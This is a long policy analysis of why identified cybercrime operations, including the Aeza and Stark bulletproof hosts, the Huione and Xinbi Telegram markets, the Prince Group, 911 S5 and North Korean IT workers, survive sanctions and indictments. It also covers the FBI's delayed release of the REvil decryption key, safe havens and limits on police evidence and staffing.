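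Britain sanctioned Aeza International in September, but Recorded Future found it still on the British company register in November. That month Britain also sanctioned its Russian parent, Aeza Group, according to Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025).

The EU had not sanctioned Aeza by December 2025. Vejnbender reports that Aeza could therefore keep operating there, and that the European Commission declined to say whether it planned sanctions. This mattered because Aeza had servers in Europe and routed about half of its British company's address blocks through aurologic.

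The most recent count of Aeza's IP addresses comes from *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, published in October 2026 by Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that investigates online disinformation and attacks on the media. Antipov (2026) summarises the findings for a Russian security site in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses in late 2022. By September 2026, Aeza International and a linked company, NetCrafters, together had more than 137,000. Qurium identified eleven legal entities that held over two thirds of them.

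This is strong evidence that Aeza's network survived, but not that sanctions had no effect. Some of the growth came before July 2025, and the two counts don't show how much. The 2026 figure also includes a second company, and many of the addresses may serve lawful customers.

### The carriers' case for neutrality

The upstream carrier looks like the best place to cut off a host that has its own network number. Recorded Future counted more than a dozen suspect hosts among the customers of one carrier, aurologic. One of them, Global-Data System, routed all eleven of its address blocks only through aurologic. Aurologic could have taken that network off the internet by itself, at least until the host found another carrier.

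Aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, argues that a carrier should be neutral. In June 2024, reporters for CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024), an investigation of a Russian disinformation campaign, showed him a fake news article traced to his company's network. He replied that this wasn't definitive proof and that he would act when the authorities contacted him. He also said that if he threw everyone out, he would eventually have no sales.

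After the US sanctions, Hofmann wrote on a hosting forum that Aeza Group was not his customer. Recorded Future confirmed that aurologic wasn't carrying Aeza Group's own network in November 2025. But aurologic was still a major carrier for Aeza International, which the US had sanctioned on the same day as Aeza Group.

He may well have been within the law. German and EU rules do not generally require carriers to monitor their customers, and a carrier's duty to act begins when it actually knows of illegal use. Under aurologic's terms, staff check a complaint and forward it to the customer. They may then block the individual address if nobody has fixed the problem within 24 hours.

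Penzev said Aeza also forwarded complaints to its customers. A complaint about a criminal's server can therefore pass from the carrier to the host, then to a reseller, and finally to the criminal. Even if the carrier blocks the address, a host with thousands of other addresses loses little.

Carriers still have some reason to stay neutral, because cutting off a suspect host may also take lawful customers offline. Intel 471 itself advises companies not to block an entire hosting provider merely because of its associations. A carrier that relied on blocklists would also be letting fallible private organisations decide who can use the internet. But the case for neutrality is much weaker for Aeza International, because two governments had publicly named it and explained why.

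Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* reports that several carriers cut off hosts after its investigation with CORRECTIV. DataCamp, a British provider, ended its contract with Aeza, but Aeza announced in August 2024 that it had switched to aurologic.

If aurologic refused as well, other carriers might take its place. Recorded Future found that only about 13.5% of the main control servers of DDoSia, a pro-Russian project that floods websites with traffic, were on networks that aurologic ran or carried between July 2024 and July 2025. A joint refusal would be harder to get around, but carriers compete with one another, and any that didn't join could take the business.

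Police can also arrest the people who take over a sanctioned host's equipment. The EU sanctioned the host Stark Industries in May 2025 for enabling Russian cyber operations. Press reports gave its owners about 12 days' warning, and they moved many of their IP addresses to a new Moldovan company. In June the host also took a new brand name, controlled by a Dutch company, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025).

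KrebsOnSecurity reported that in May 2026 Dutch police seized 800 servers and arrested the co-owners of two hosting companies that had taken over Stark's infrastructure. The takeover had kept Stark's network running for about a year, but it had also put people within reach of the Dutch police. A Russian host that needs European servers may have to keep finding Europeans willing to risk arrest.

### What MaxiDed's records suggested about costs

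Researchers usually have to study bulletproof hosts from outside, but *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) draws on the records of MaxiDed, a host in the Netherlands that authorities dismantled in 2018 by seizing its servers. The team included researchers from Delft University of Technology and New York University, and members of the Dutch police's high-tech crime unit.

Researchers found that bulletproof hosting had become more like a marketplace. Hundreds of legitimate hosting companies supplied the machines, and there were more machines than customers wanted. KrebsOnSecurity reported at the time that the researchers saw few points in this supply chain where outsiders could usefully intervene. But profit margins were so thin that even a small rise in costs might make the business unsustainable.

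This fits a host that resells other companies' machines, because such a host can easily replace any one supplier. It fits less well for a host like Global-Data System, which had its own network number and a single carrier. The best place to apply pressure therefore depends on how the host is set up, and Yalishanda used both arrangements.

Thin margins suggest strong competition among bulletproof hosts, so if every host's costs rose, they could all raise their prices. A ransomware group with an income in the millions would hardly notice the increase. If only one host's costs rose, it might go out of business, but its customers could move to a rival.

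MaxiDed was also only one company, and it closed in 2018. Yalishanda charged high prices and had wealthier customers, so he could probably absorb higher costs. Aeza has survived two rounds of US sanctions and repeated reorganisations, which suggests its margins were wider than MaxiDed's or that changing companies is cheap.

In a 2026 analysis, Intel 471 is more hopeful about acting against suppliers. It concludes that lasting results depend on disrupting upstream hosting, domain registration, payments and trusted intermediaries, as well as the hosts themselves. Nobody has yet done all of this to Media Land or Aeza, so neither case shows whether it would work.

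### What the sanctions changed

The clearest sign of financial damage is at Smart Digital Ideas. Serbia's central bank told reporters that the company had been unable to access its bank deposits since December 2025. The bank gave no reason, but the company lost access within weeks of the US sanctions. This may not have hurt Aeza much, because Smart Digital Ideas had no registered employees and may have held little money. Customers of small Russian hosts also often pay in cryptocurrency, which they can still do when a host's bank account is frozen.

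Sanctions changed the names on Aeza's addresses much more than its ability to use them. They probably complicated its business, since each new company needs an owner, paperwork and a carrier willing to deal with it, but Aeza could set up new companies faster than governments could respond. Media Land seems to have changed less, and was still announcing addresses under its old network number two months after the sanctions.

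There is little sign that criminals left either host because of sanctions. They already knew what kind of company they were dealing with. Yalishanda's regular customers started leaving in April 2026, when his service failed and he disappeared.

By June, about 280 of the active domains no longer led to machines known to be Yalishanda's. The most common new destination was Cloudflare, a large US company, with 84 domains. This may be modest progress, because US officials want to push criminals towards ordinary hosts that respond to complaints. But Cloudflare can also relay traffic to a server elsewhere, so some of those sites may still have been running on a bulletproof host.

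## How did large fraud operations run for years in plain view?

Four large fraud operations carried on for years while researchers, journalists or governments described them in public. They are Huione, a Cambodian group that served online scammers; the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate accused of running scam compounds; 911 S5, which sold access to infected home computers; and the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names. When Huione came under pressure, it moved its payment business to a new company, much as Aeza had done with its network.

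### Huione Guarantee

Huione Guarantee started in 2021 as a network of Chinese-language chat groups on the messaging app Telegram. Thousands of merchants used it to sell scammers goods and services such as stolen personal data, fake investment websites and money laundering. Some sold tasers and electrified shackles, which guards use on trafficked workers in scam compounds.

The marketplace acted as a trusted middleman. Each merchant left a deposit, which Huione could use to compensate a customer who paid and got nothing. Payments were in USDT, a cryptocurrency issued by Tether that tracks the US dollar. The business therefore depended on two outside companies, Telegram and Tether.

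Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publicly exposed the marketplace in July 2024. SoS-VO's *Huione Guarantee Marketplace Exposed as Front for Cybercrime* reports Elliptic's finding that merchants had taken at least $11 billion in three years, though Elliptic said it could not tie every payment to a crime. In the same disclosure, Elliptic said that a cousin of Cambodia's prime minister owned the parent company, Huione Group.

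The marketplace kept growing after it was exposed. Monthly payments into it rose by 51% between July 2024 and January 2025, according to The Hacker News' *HuiOne Telegram Market* (2025). Elliptic's estimate of the total also rose, from $11 billion to $24 billion. New business can't explain the whole increase, because that would mean more than $2 billion a month, so Elliptic had presumably traced more of the older payments.

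Huione used these months to prepare for trouble. It renamed the marketplace Haowang Guarantee in October 2024, and in December it announced that it was buying a stake in a rival, Tudou Guarantee. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, reports that the stake was 30% and that Huione also launched its own cryptocurrency, which it claimed nobody could freeze.

In May 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed to cut Huione Group off from the American financial system, and it made the rule final that October (FinCEN, 2025). The rule forbids US banks to hold correspondent accounts for Huione. Foreign institutions use these accounts to make dollar payments. The rule probably threatened the group's payment company more than its marketplace, which ran on USDT.

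But Telegram banned thousands of the marketplace's channels shortly after the proposal, and Huione announced it was closing. By then the marketplace had handled at least $31 billion, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Tom Robinson, who wrote it, co-founded Elliptic, so most of the public figures for these markets come from one company.

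#### Where the sellers went

Huione told its merchants to move to Tudou, and many did. *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*, by TRM Labs, another tracing company, found that Tudou's daily incoming payments rose nearly 70-fold. Former Huione sellers were using the same cryptocurrency wallets as before. Telegram had also banned a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee, which opened new channels.

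By January 2026, Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month. Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (2026), which quotes a report in Wired, describes the trade as larger than ever after a brief drop.

Telegram could have banned the new channels too, but it decided to stop banning these markets. It argued that they gave Chinese users a way around government limits on moving money abroad, and some customers may well have wanted only that. Robinson replies that Xinbi is almost entirely devoted to scams, and the goods on sale make his account more believable than Telegram's.

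Tudou closed in early 2026, after pressure from Chinese police. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Tudou's gambling business was still running when the Telegram groups shut. Xinbi then became the leading market, with about $35 million a day.

The US acted against Xinbi in September 2026. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) describes sanctions, a warrant to seize the Telegram channels, and the seizure of $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help. The main channel disappeared. Xinbi complained to its users about Tether and said it would switch to USDD, a cryptocurrency that is harder to seize.

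The money taken equals about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover. But it may have been a much larger share of what Xinbi owned, since most of the turnover belongs to merchants and their customers. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but to find it very hard under sanctions.

Xinbi's merchants may not have needed to wait for a closed market to reopen. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles a seller that was already advertising on both Xinbi and another market, Dabai Guarantee. If either market closes, such a seller can keep trading on the other the same day.

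#### The payment company

Huione's payment business also appears to have continued under a new name after losing its licence. Cambodia's central bank revoked Huione Pay's licence in March 2025 and licensed H-Pay in June. By November, H-Pay's signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches. FinCEN (2026) gives further evidence that the two were one business. A journalist who contacted a Huione Pay hotline was told to use H-Pay's app, and after a run on deposits in December, a note on H-Pay's door offered customers a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan".

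The central bank that closed Huione Pay licensed its replacement about three months later. Officials may have missed the connection, but it should have been easy to see from the street.

The central bank also revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026. FinCEN expects another successor, and in June it proposed extending its rule to H-Pay and to any company that takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. FinCEN would then not need to write a new rule for each name, but banks would still have to recognise the successor.

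On the same day, 13 months after the marketplace officially closed, the Justice Department announced that it had seized a cloud computing account that ran part of Huione's internal systems.

### The Prince Group

The Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest companies, owned resorts, hotels and other projects. US prosecutors say its chairman, Chen Zhi, also directed compounds where people were forced to work. Fake job advertisements drew in the workers, who then had to befriend strangers online and talk them into sham cryptocurrency investments, a method known as pig butchering. The group has denied wrongdoing.

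Detecting a scam compound takes little skill, because it is a group of buildings, often with guards and barred windows, and people who escape can say where it is. Radio Free Asia was reporting on the Prince Group's alleged criminal links by early 2024. In June 2025 Amnesty International identified more than 50 compounds across Cambodia and accused the government of failing to stop the abuse, though its report covered the whole industry rather than the Prince Group in particular.

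It is harder to prove who owns a compound and where the money goes. In an indictment filed in New York on 8 October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that he and others had used political influence and bribes to keep police away. *Pig Butchering, Phone Farms, and a $15 Billion Forfeiture* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a scheme that had lasted almost ten years.

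Prosecutors also asked a court to confiscate about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion. It was the largest such case the department had ever brought. The US already controlled the coins, so it could take them without Cambodia's help, but it needed that help to arrest Chen, who was still free.

#### Chen's removal to China

Cambodia sent Chen to China instead, and Chinese officers escorted him from Phnom Penh on 7 January 2026, 12 weeks after the indictment became public. According to *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Li Xiong followed on 1 April and Liu Ren on 17 June. Robinson identifies Li as the chairman of Huione Group, which Chinese authorities call a subsidiary of the Prince Group.

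In July, Chinese prosecutors also charged Chen with intentional injury, which could carry the death penalty (Zhang, 2026, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*).

The US indictment probably made Chen a liability to Cambodia, but we can't tell how much that mattered. China had its own reasons to want these men. Chinese police say Liu's group ran gambling websites that aggressively sought customers in China (Zhang, 2026, *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*). China is also Cambodia's most important foreign partner, so its requests are hard to refuse.

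The indictment gave few clues about where Chen's alleged accomplices lived. Ten months later, The Star's *Unmasked* (2026) reported that several of his top associates had held substantial assets in Singapore.

The fate of the compounds is less clear. FinCEN describes one compound, #8 Park, which displayed signs of a company allegedly linked to the Prince Group. It had a Huione Pay shop. After Huione Pay lost its licence, H-Pay took over the shop, and the compound's managers made everyone inside use it. So the compound kept operating through at least the first round of measures against its payment company.

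The wider industry has survived Chen's arrest. Robinson, writing after April 2026, gave an estimate of 300,000 trafficked workers in Southeast Asian compounds. Enforcement has disrupted the Prince Group's leadership and finances, but nobody has shown publicly that the compounds it allegedly ran are all empty.

### 911 S5

911 S5 was a residential proxy service, which let customers send their internet traffic through other people's home computers. A bank or government office would then see an ordinary household's IP address instead of the fraudster's.

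The owners of the home computers had usually installed a free VPN, a program that promises to hide its user's internet address. The program contained hidden malware that opened the machine to 911 S5's customers. Prosecutors say Yunhe Wang, a Chinese citizen, and others spread this malware from 2014 to July 2022. The network grew to include machines behind more than 19 million internet addresses in nearly 200 countries.

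The 911 S5 botnet was especially useful for defrauding US Covid-19 relief programmes. Someone with a stolen American identity could file a claim through a computer near the real person's home, so the claim would look normal to a fraud filter. The Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* puts the resulting fraud in the billions of dollars. Wang, the botnet's administrator, made at least $99 million by selling access, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024).

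Individual frauds were easy to detect, at least eventually, but each pointed to an innocent household. The service advertised for customers, but for years no public account connected it to the frauds and showed who ran it.

Brian Krebs, the journalist who had exposed the bulletproof host Yalishanda, named Wang in a July 2022 investigation. About ten days later 911 S5 shut down, and its operators said hackers had destroyed its data (Krebs on Security, 2024). The timing suggests that the publicity may have prompted the attack or given Wang a reason to leave, but neither has been proved.

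Closing the 911 S5 website, eight years after the service began, only appeared to stop the operation, because the malware was still on people's computers. SecurityWeek's *Massive 911 S5 Botnet Dismantled, Chinese Mastermind Arrested* describes how the operation came back as Cloud Router. Wang lost his customers for a while when the website closed, but he could build a new one and attract others.

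Police arrested Wang in Singapore on 24 May 2024. The US also sanctioned him, two other people and three companies based in Thailand. According to details quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Justice Department Took Down the 911 S5 Botnet* (2024), officers seized 23 domains, more than 70 servers and assets worth about $30 million, and identified another $30 million that they could confiscate. The two sums together are about 60% of the profits Wang allegedly made.

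The servers included those behind both the old service and the new one, and US officials said the operation had closed the hidden access to infected machines. This time the authorities had the operator, much of his money and the systems he needed to start again. There has been no widely reported return under Wang's control since, so this case is the closest of the four to suppression, although other people still sell the same kind of service.

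### North Korean IT workers

The North Korean scheme is different because the workers do the jobs they are hired for. A North Korean programmer, often living in China or Russia, applies for a remote job using an American's stolen or borrowed identity. If the application succeeds, the employer mails a laptop to a US address.

A paid helper receives the employer's laptop, plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Some helpers keep dozens of these machines at home, an arrangement known as a laptop farm. The employer sees a login from the helper's location, such as Texas. The salary passes through the helper's accounts or a shell company, and launderers then move it to North Korea.

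The US government identified North Korea as the state behind this fraud very early. In September 2018 the Treasury sanctioned a technology company in China and its sister company in Russia, saying that North Koreans secretly ran both. In May 2022 the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned employers about the fraud and described the signs to look for.

But a company that knows North Korea runs the scheme still has to work out which of its applicants are North Korean, and it has to start again with each new hire. An employer who catches a worker can fire them and warn the police, but the worker can then apply somewhere else under another name.

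#### Indictments, raids and sanctions

Prosecutors have charged many of the workers and their managers. SecurityWeek's *Fake IT Workers Funneled Millions to North Korea, DOJ Says* covers a St. Louis indictment of 14 North Koreans. None is likely to stand trial unless they travel to a country that would hand them over.

American helpers are easier to prosecute. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities, placed workers at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million. In another group of cases, the department announced guilty pleas by four Americans and a Ukrainian who supplied identities.

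In September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The following month prosecutors announced charges against 14 people (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Two Americans were accused of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 employers. Officials would not say whether the two cases were connected (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*), so the $3 million may be unrelated to the Texas laptops.

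Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026) reports that one of the helpers, in Virginia, held a top secret security clearance, so not all helpers are desperate or marginalized people.

Sanctions have not stopped the flow of money either. In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two Russians accused of laundering the pay of North Korean IT workers. One of them allegedly also supported Alis, a North Korean company that the US had already sanctioned in 2024 (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). In the same round, the Treasury sanctioned a senior Alis employee whose job in Russia was to make sure workers met their earnings targets.

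#### How large the scheme is

The best estimates of the North Korean remote workers' total earnings are rough. United Nations experts reported in 2024 that the workers brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. When the US imposed an earlier round of sanctions in March 2026, officials still spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CBS News' *U.S. imposes sanctions over North Korean scheme to use remote workers*.

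The individual cases are tiny by comparison. The $3 million in the October indictment is about 1% of one year's income, even at the low end of the UN range, and the workers took more than a year to earn it. Prosecutors would need to break up a great many networks of that size to noticeably reduce North Korea's income. The cases may still deter some potential helpers, but there are no good figures on how many.

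### What protected each operation

The four operations had different kinds of protection, and the authorities eventually found a way to act against each. The table's dates show when each operation was publicly identified and attributed. Police and intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

| Operation | Identified | Attributed | First major disruption | Suppressed? | Main protection | Dependence used against it |
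|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | 2024 | 2024, to Huione Group | May 2025, Telegram ban | The marketplace closed, but sellers moved | Political ties and a tolerant platform | Telegram |
| Prince Group | By 2024 | October 2025, US charges against Chen | October 2025, action to confiscate bitcoin | Leaders in custody, compounds unclear | Alleged political protection in Cambodia | Cambodia's willingness to shelter Chen |
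| 911 S5 | 2022 | 2022, to Wang | July 2022, shutdown after reported hack | Apparently, since May 2024 | Traffic that looked like ordinary households | Wang's presence in Singapore and his central servers |
| North Korean IT workers | 2018 | 2018, to North Korea | No single action | No | A state that owns the scheme | American helpers, so far with little effect on the total |

Political protection lasted a long time in Cambodia and then ended within weeks. Chen's safety depended on one government, and he had nowhere to go once it decided he was no longer worth the trouble. The same thing may have happened to Li.

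North Korea's workers don't have this weakness, because the government that would have to give them up collects their wages. Other governments can press China and Russia to expel them, but both countries have had years of notice, and the Treasury was still finding delegations of workers in Russia in 2026.

Dependence on a platform made these markets quicker to disrupt. Telegram closed thousands of channels without a trial or an extradition, which did more damage to Huione Guarantee in a few days than ten months of publicity had. But a ban works only while the platform enforces it. Xinbi also depended on Telegram, and it grew into the leading market because Telegram stopped enforcing its ban.

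Tether may be able to apply more pressure, because it can freeze USDT in a wallet wherever the owner lives. It froze some of Huione's money after the 2024 exposure, which may be why Huione wanted its own cryptocurrency. Xinbi's plan to switch to USDD would also avoid Tether's freezes. But Xinbi could lose customers by switching, since merchants and launderers want a currency that other people will readily accept.

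Spreading the harm over many victims helped all four operations keep running. 911 S5's infected computers were in nearly 200 countries, so each police force had at most a small part of the evidence. The North Korean workers in the October 2026 indictment took an average of about $43,000 from each employer but did some programming in return, so an employer may prefer to end the contract quietly.

Employers could cut off much of the North Korean scheme by meeting new staff in person before giving them a laptop. The workers could send helpers in their place, but the helpers would also have to pass as programmers. However, each company has to decide for itself whether these meetings are worth the expense, and most will never knowingly come across a North Korean applicant.

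## Why does knowing who is responsible so often not lead to stopping them?

Governments sanctioned the operator of Media Land more than six years after his passport appeared on a journalist's website. There are at least seven reasons why identifying an offender can fail to stop them for so long. Some apply because offenders are people, with citizenships and governments that may protect them. Others come from the technology offenders use or from how defenders divide up their work.

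Two of these reasons are easiest to see in the history of REvil, which ran one of the first large ransomware services. In 2021 the FBI had access to REvil's servers and chose to wait. In 2022 Russia stopped sheltering some of the group's members.

### Choosing to keep watching

Investigators who get inside an operation usually lose the ability to monitor it once they act, because the operators look for the leak. So investigators may delay disrupting it even when they know who is responsible and have the access they need.

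In early July 2021, REvil attacked Kaseya, a Florida company whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. The ransomware could spread through those firms to businesses that had never heard of Kaseya. Kaseya reported 54 directly infected clients and 800 to 1,500 infected businesses in all, according to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*. CPO Magazine reports that REvil offered Kaseya a master key for $70 million.

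The FBI took the decryption key from REvil's servers soon after the attack. Schneier (2021), in *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*, quotes a Washington Post report that the FBI kept the key secret with the agreement of other agencies. It did so partly because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the group.

REvil went offline on 13 July, before the FBI could carry out its plan. The FBI released the decryption key on 21 July, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking* (2021). By then, many businesses had spent heavily to recover without it.

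That September, the leading Democrat and Republican on the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to the FBI's director to ask for an explanation of the delay. They said it might have cost victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars.

The FBI said it needed time for testing, but that probably explains little of its 19-day delay in sharing the decryption key, unless it didn't know how quickly an outside company could build and test its own tool. Bryan Vorndran, who led the FBI's cyber division, told a hearing in November that criminals in Russia had written the unlocking tool, so the bureau had to check it for hidden ways into victims' networks, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But when the security company Emsisoft received the FBI's material through Kaseya, it extracted the key, built its own tool and tested it within ten minutes, according to Slashdot's *Why the FBI Held Back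 a Ransomware Decryption Key for 19 Days*.

Vorndran gave a stronger defence when he compared withholding the key to letting a loved one suffer a little discomfort to eradicate a disease. Releasing the key would have helped the victims of one attack but would not have stopped REvil from attacking others. Nobody at the FBI could have known in the first week of July that the group was about to vanish.

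This argument only covers the days up to 13 July, but the FBI held the key for eight more days after its target had disappeared. It may have hoped that REvil would soon return, and the group was attacking again by mid-September. According to the passage Schneier quotes, a government assessment found the harm less severe than officials had first feared, which may have made waiting seem more acceptable.

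Watching can help, as it did when police infiltrated LockBit and obtained thousands of keys and the affiliates' records. But Eurojust and Europol's *Common Challenges in Cybercrime* (2025) dates the start of the European judicial case against LockBit to April 2022, almost two years before Operation Cronos, and the affiliates kept attacking in the meantime. Most of that delay probably came from ordinary investigative work rather than a decision to wait.

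### Safe havens and state ties

A safe haven is a country whose authorities will not arrest or extradite the people responsible. Investigators can therefore have a name, an address and strong evidence and still be unable to get the suspect arrested.

TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* argues that every significant cybercrime conviction of recent years involved a defendant in a country that cooperated with the US. Most of those convicted were affiliates or mid-level operators, while the alleged leaders of LockBit and Evil Corp are believed to be in Russia.

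The cases of 2026 fit this pattern. An Armenian man extradited from Ukraine pleaded guilty to his part in the Ryuk ransomware operation (Muncaster, 2026, *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge*). The creator of the Ransom Cartel ransomware fled Spain but did not reach home, and a US court sentenced him to 16 years in prison (Antipov). Georgia extradited a Russian web developer accused of helping to steal millions from bank accounts, and he has pleaded not guilty (Warminsky, 2026, *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*). In November, Italy extradited a Kazakh national accused of attacks on American hospitals and schools (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy*).

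The risk a Russian hacker runs by travelling abroad is hard to estimate. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) reports three extraditions in about three months, but Eckel, in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, describes such arrests abroad as now relatively rare. These accounts can both be true if most suspects have learned not to travel abroad.

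Hackers are even safer in a haven country if they have ties to its government. A government that gives hackers tasks, as Russian intelligence allegedly did with Evil Corp, loses their help if it hands them over.

Treaties help mainly with countries that already want to cooperate. TechTarget reports that more than 80 countries have ratified the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, but Russia and China take no part in it. The newer UN convention had 74 signatories by mid-2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect.

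Arrests can rise sharply when a government is willing to act, as they did in India. Indian police and the FBI began working together in 2022 against call centres that pose as technical support or government offices. In 2024, their 11 joint operations led to more than 215 arrests, a 700% increase on the year before, according to CyberScoop. There was no obvious fall in fraud. Reported losses among Americans over 60 rose by 43% that year, although that figure covers many other kinds of fraud.

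#### Russia's arrest of REvil members

In January 2022, Russia arrested several REvil members at the request of the US. Jones writes in The Register that it remains unclear why Russia agreed. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, so we can't tell whether more arrests would otherwise have followed.

The first verdicts took almost three years. In October 2024, a military court in St Petersburg convicted Artem Zaets, Alexei Malozemov, Daniil Puzyrevsky and Ruslan Khansvyarov of illegally handling payments, according to *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering* (Paganini, 2024). The court also convicted Khansvyarov and Puzyrevsky, whom Russian authorities describe as REvil's founder, of using and distributing malware. Zaets received four and a half years and Malozemov five, according to a Russian newspaper report summarised in *Four REvil Ransomware Members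 Sentenced in Rare Russian Cybercrime Convictions* (Lymphocyte).

In June 2025, another St Petersburg court sentenced four more REvil members to five years each, then released them immediately because of the time they had already spent in detention. *Four REvil Hackers Freed After Time Served in Russian Custody* (Stahie, 2025) names them as Andrei Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotayev. Their victims were mainly American, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

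When Russia withdrew its protection, at least eight men whom no other government could reach spent years in custody. Nobody had to extradite them or lure them abroad. But Russia decided what to charge them with and when to release them. The October convictions were for payment and malware offences, not for extorting businesses, and the sentences were far shorter than the 16 years that the creator of the Ransom Cartel ransomware received in the US. The four released men are presumably as safe from American prosecutors as they were in 2021, provided they stay in Russia.

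REvil is now defunct. The arrests may have helped end it, but it had already gone offline once before them, so they can't be the only cause.

### Proof that a court accepts

A security analyst can reasonably publish a conclusion that is probably right, but a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person was at the keyboard, using evidence that can be shown in court. A case can therefore stop before charges are filed, even when analysts have identified a suspect who lives nearby.

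In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales closed 587 computer misuse cases because of problems with the evidence, even though they had identified a suspect and the victim supported action. Computer misuse includes hacking and malware offences. Police brought charges in only 61 cases, about a tenth as many, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*.

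But police closed many more cases, 3,190, without identifying any suspect. Attribution is therefore still the most common obstacle in everyday hacking cases. Most of these cases are probably much smaller than a ransomware attack on a hospital, so the pattern may be different for famous groups.

Some of the difficulty is technical. An internet address may not identify a suspect, because mobile operators and small internet providers often share one address among many customers. Eurojust and Europol put the maximum at about 65,000 users. Investigators could tell the users apart by their port numbers, which the provider assigns to connections, but providers don't usually record who had which one. Some EU countries require providers to keep connection records for only a few days, and others don't require them to keep any.

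The law slows investigators down. Eurojust and Europol give the example of a ransomware suspect who takes minutes to move cryptocurrency from an exchange in the Seychelles to one in the US and then to one in the British Virgin Islands. To learn that the second exchange is involved, an investigator has to send a formal request to the first country, which may take months to answer. By the time all three countries have replied, the suspect will have moved the money many more times.

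### Companies that see and agencies that may act

Security companies watch millions of computers but generally have no legal right to interfere with other people's machines. Police can get that right from a court, but they see much less. The FBI's Bryan Vorndran told Congress in 2021 that the bureau saw at most about 20% of intrusions in the US. This split between who can see an operation and who can legally act against it delays the step from detection to disruption.

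Sharing information between companies and police only partly solves the problem. Since 2022, Europol has been able to receive data directly from companies, but it can send information back only in limited circumstances. Eurojust and Europol describe this as a "one-way street". Companies may also hold back data because they are unsure what privacy law allows. They are sometimes right to be careful, because the data can identify their customers.

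The Cipher Brief commentary *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* proposes letting American defenders interrupt a theft while it is happening. It compares this to a homeowner's right to defend their property without waiting for a burglar to finish.

The comparison works best when the defender can be certain whose machine is receiving the stolen files, and criminals often deliberately make that difficult. For example, a bank that struck back at a customer of 911 S5 might have damaged the computer of someone who had merely installed a free VPN. A narrow right to block a transfer would be less dangerous than a right to break into the receiving machine, but someone would still have to judge afterwards whether the defender had picked the right target.

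The US government has moved towards using what companies know, without giving them new powers. In March 2026, an executive order directed agencies to use commercial firms' intelligence for attribution and disruption, TechTarget reports.

### Too few investigators

A shortage of investigators mainly prevents attribution, because many cases never get far enough for anyone to look for a suspect. Knowles (2026) reports in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* that recorded fraud and computer misuse offences in England and Wales rose by 88% over five years, while the number of staff in cyber and economic crime teams rose by 31%. That left 448 offences for each staff member, up from about 311 in 2020.

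No one person can investigate 448 offences in a year, so the national reporting centre chooses which ones to refer to local forces. In the year to March 2025, police recorded 55,576 computer misuse offences, and the centre referred 2,202 of them, about 4%. It does not refer reports without a workable lead, so even with more staff, some of the other 96% would not have been referred.

Large cases take a lot of specialist time. To prepare the final phase of the LockBit operation, Europol organised 27 operational meetings and four technical sessions lasting a week each, and Eurojust held five more meetings for judges and prosecutors from ten countries. Few victims can expect that much effort. Eurojust and Europol acknowledge that one country usually handles a minor investigation alone, and that police forces struggle to hire and keep data scientists and forensic experts.

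#### How few incidents lead to an arrest

*To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), published by the American think tank Third Way, gives the best-known estimate of the combined effect of these obstacles. It estimates that about 0.3% of reported cyber incidents in the US led to an arrest.

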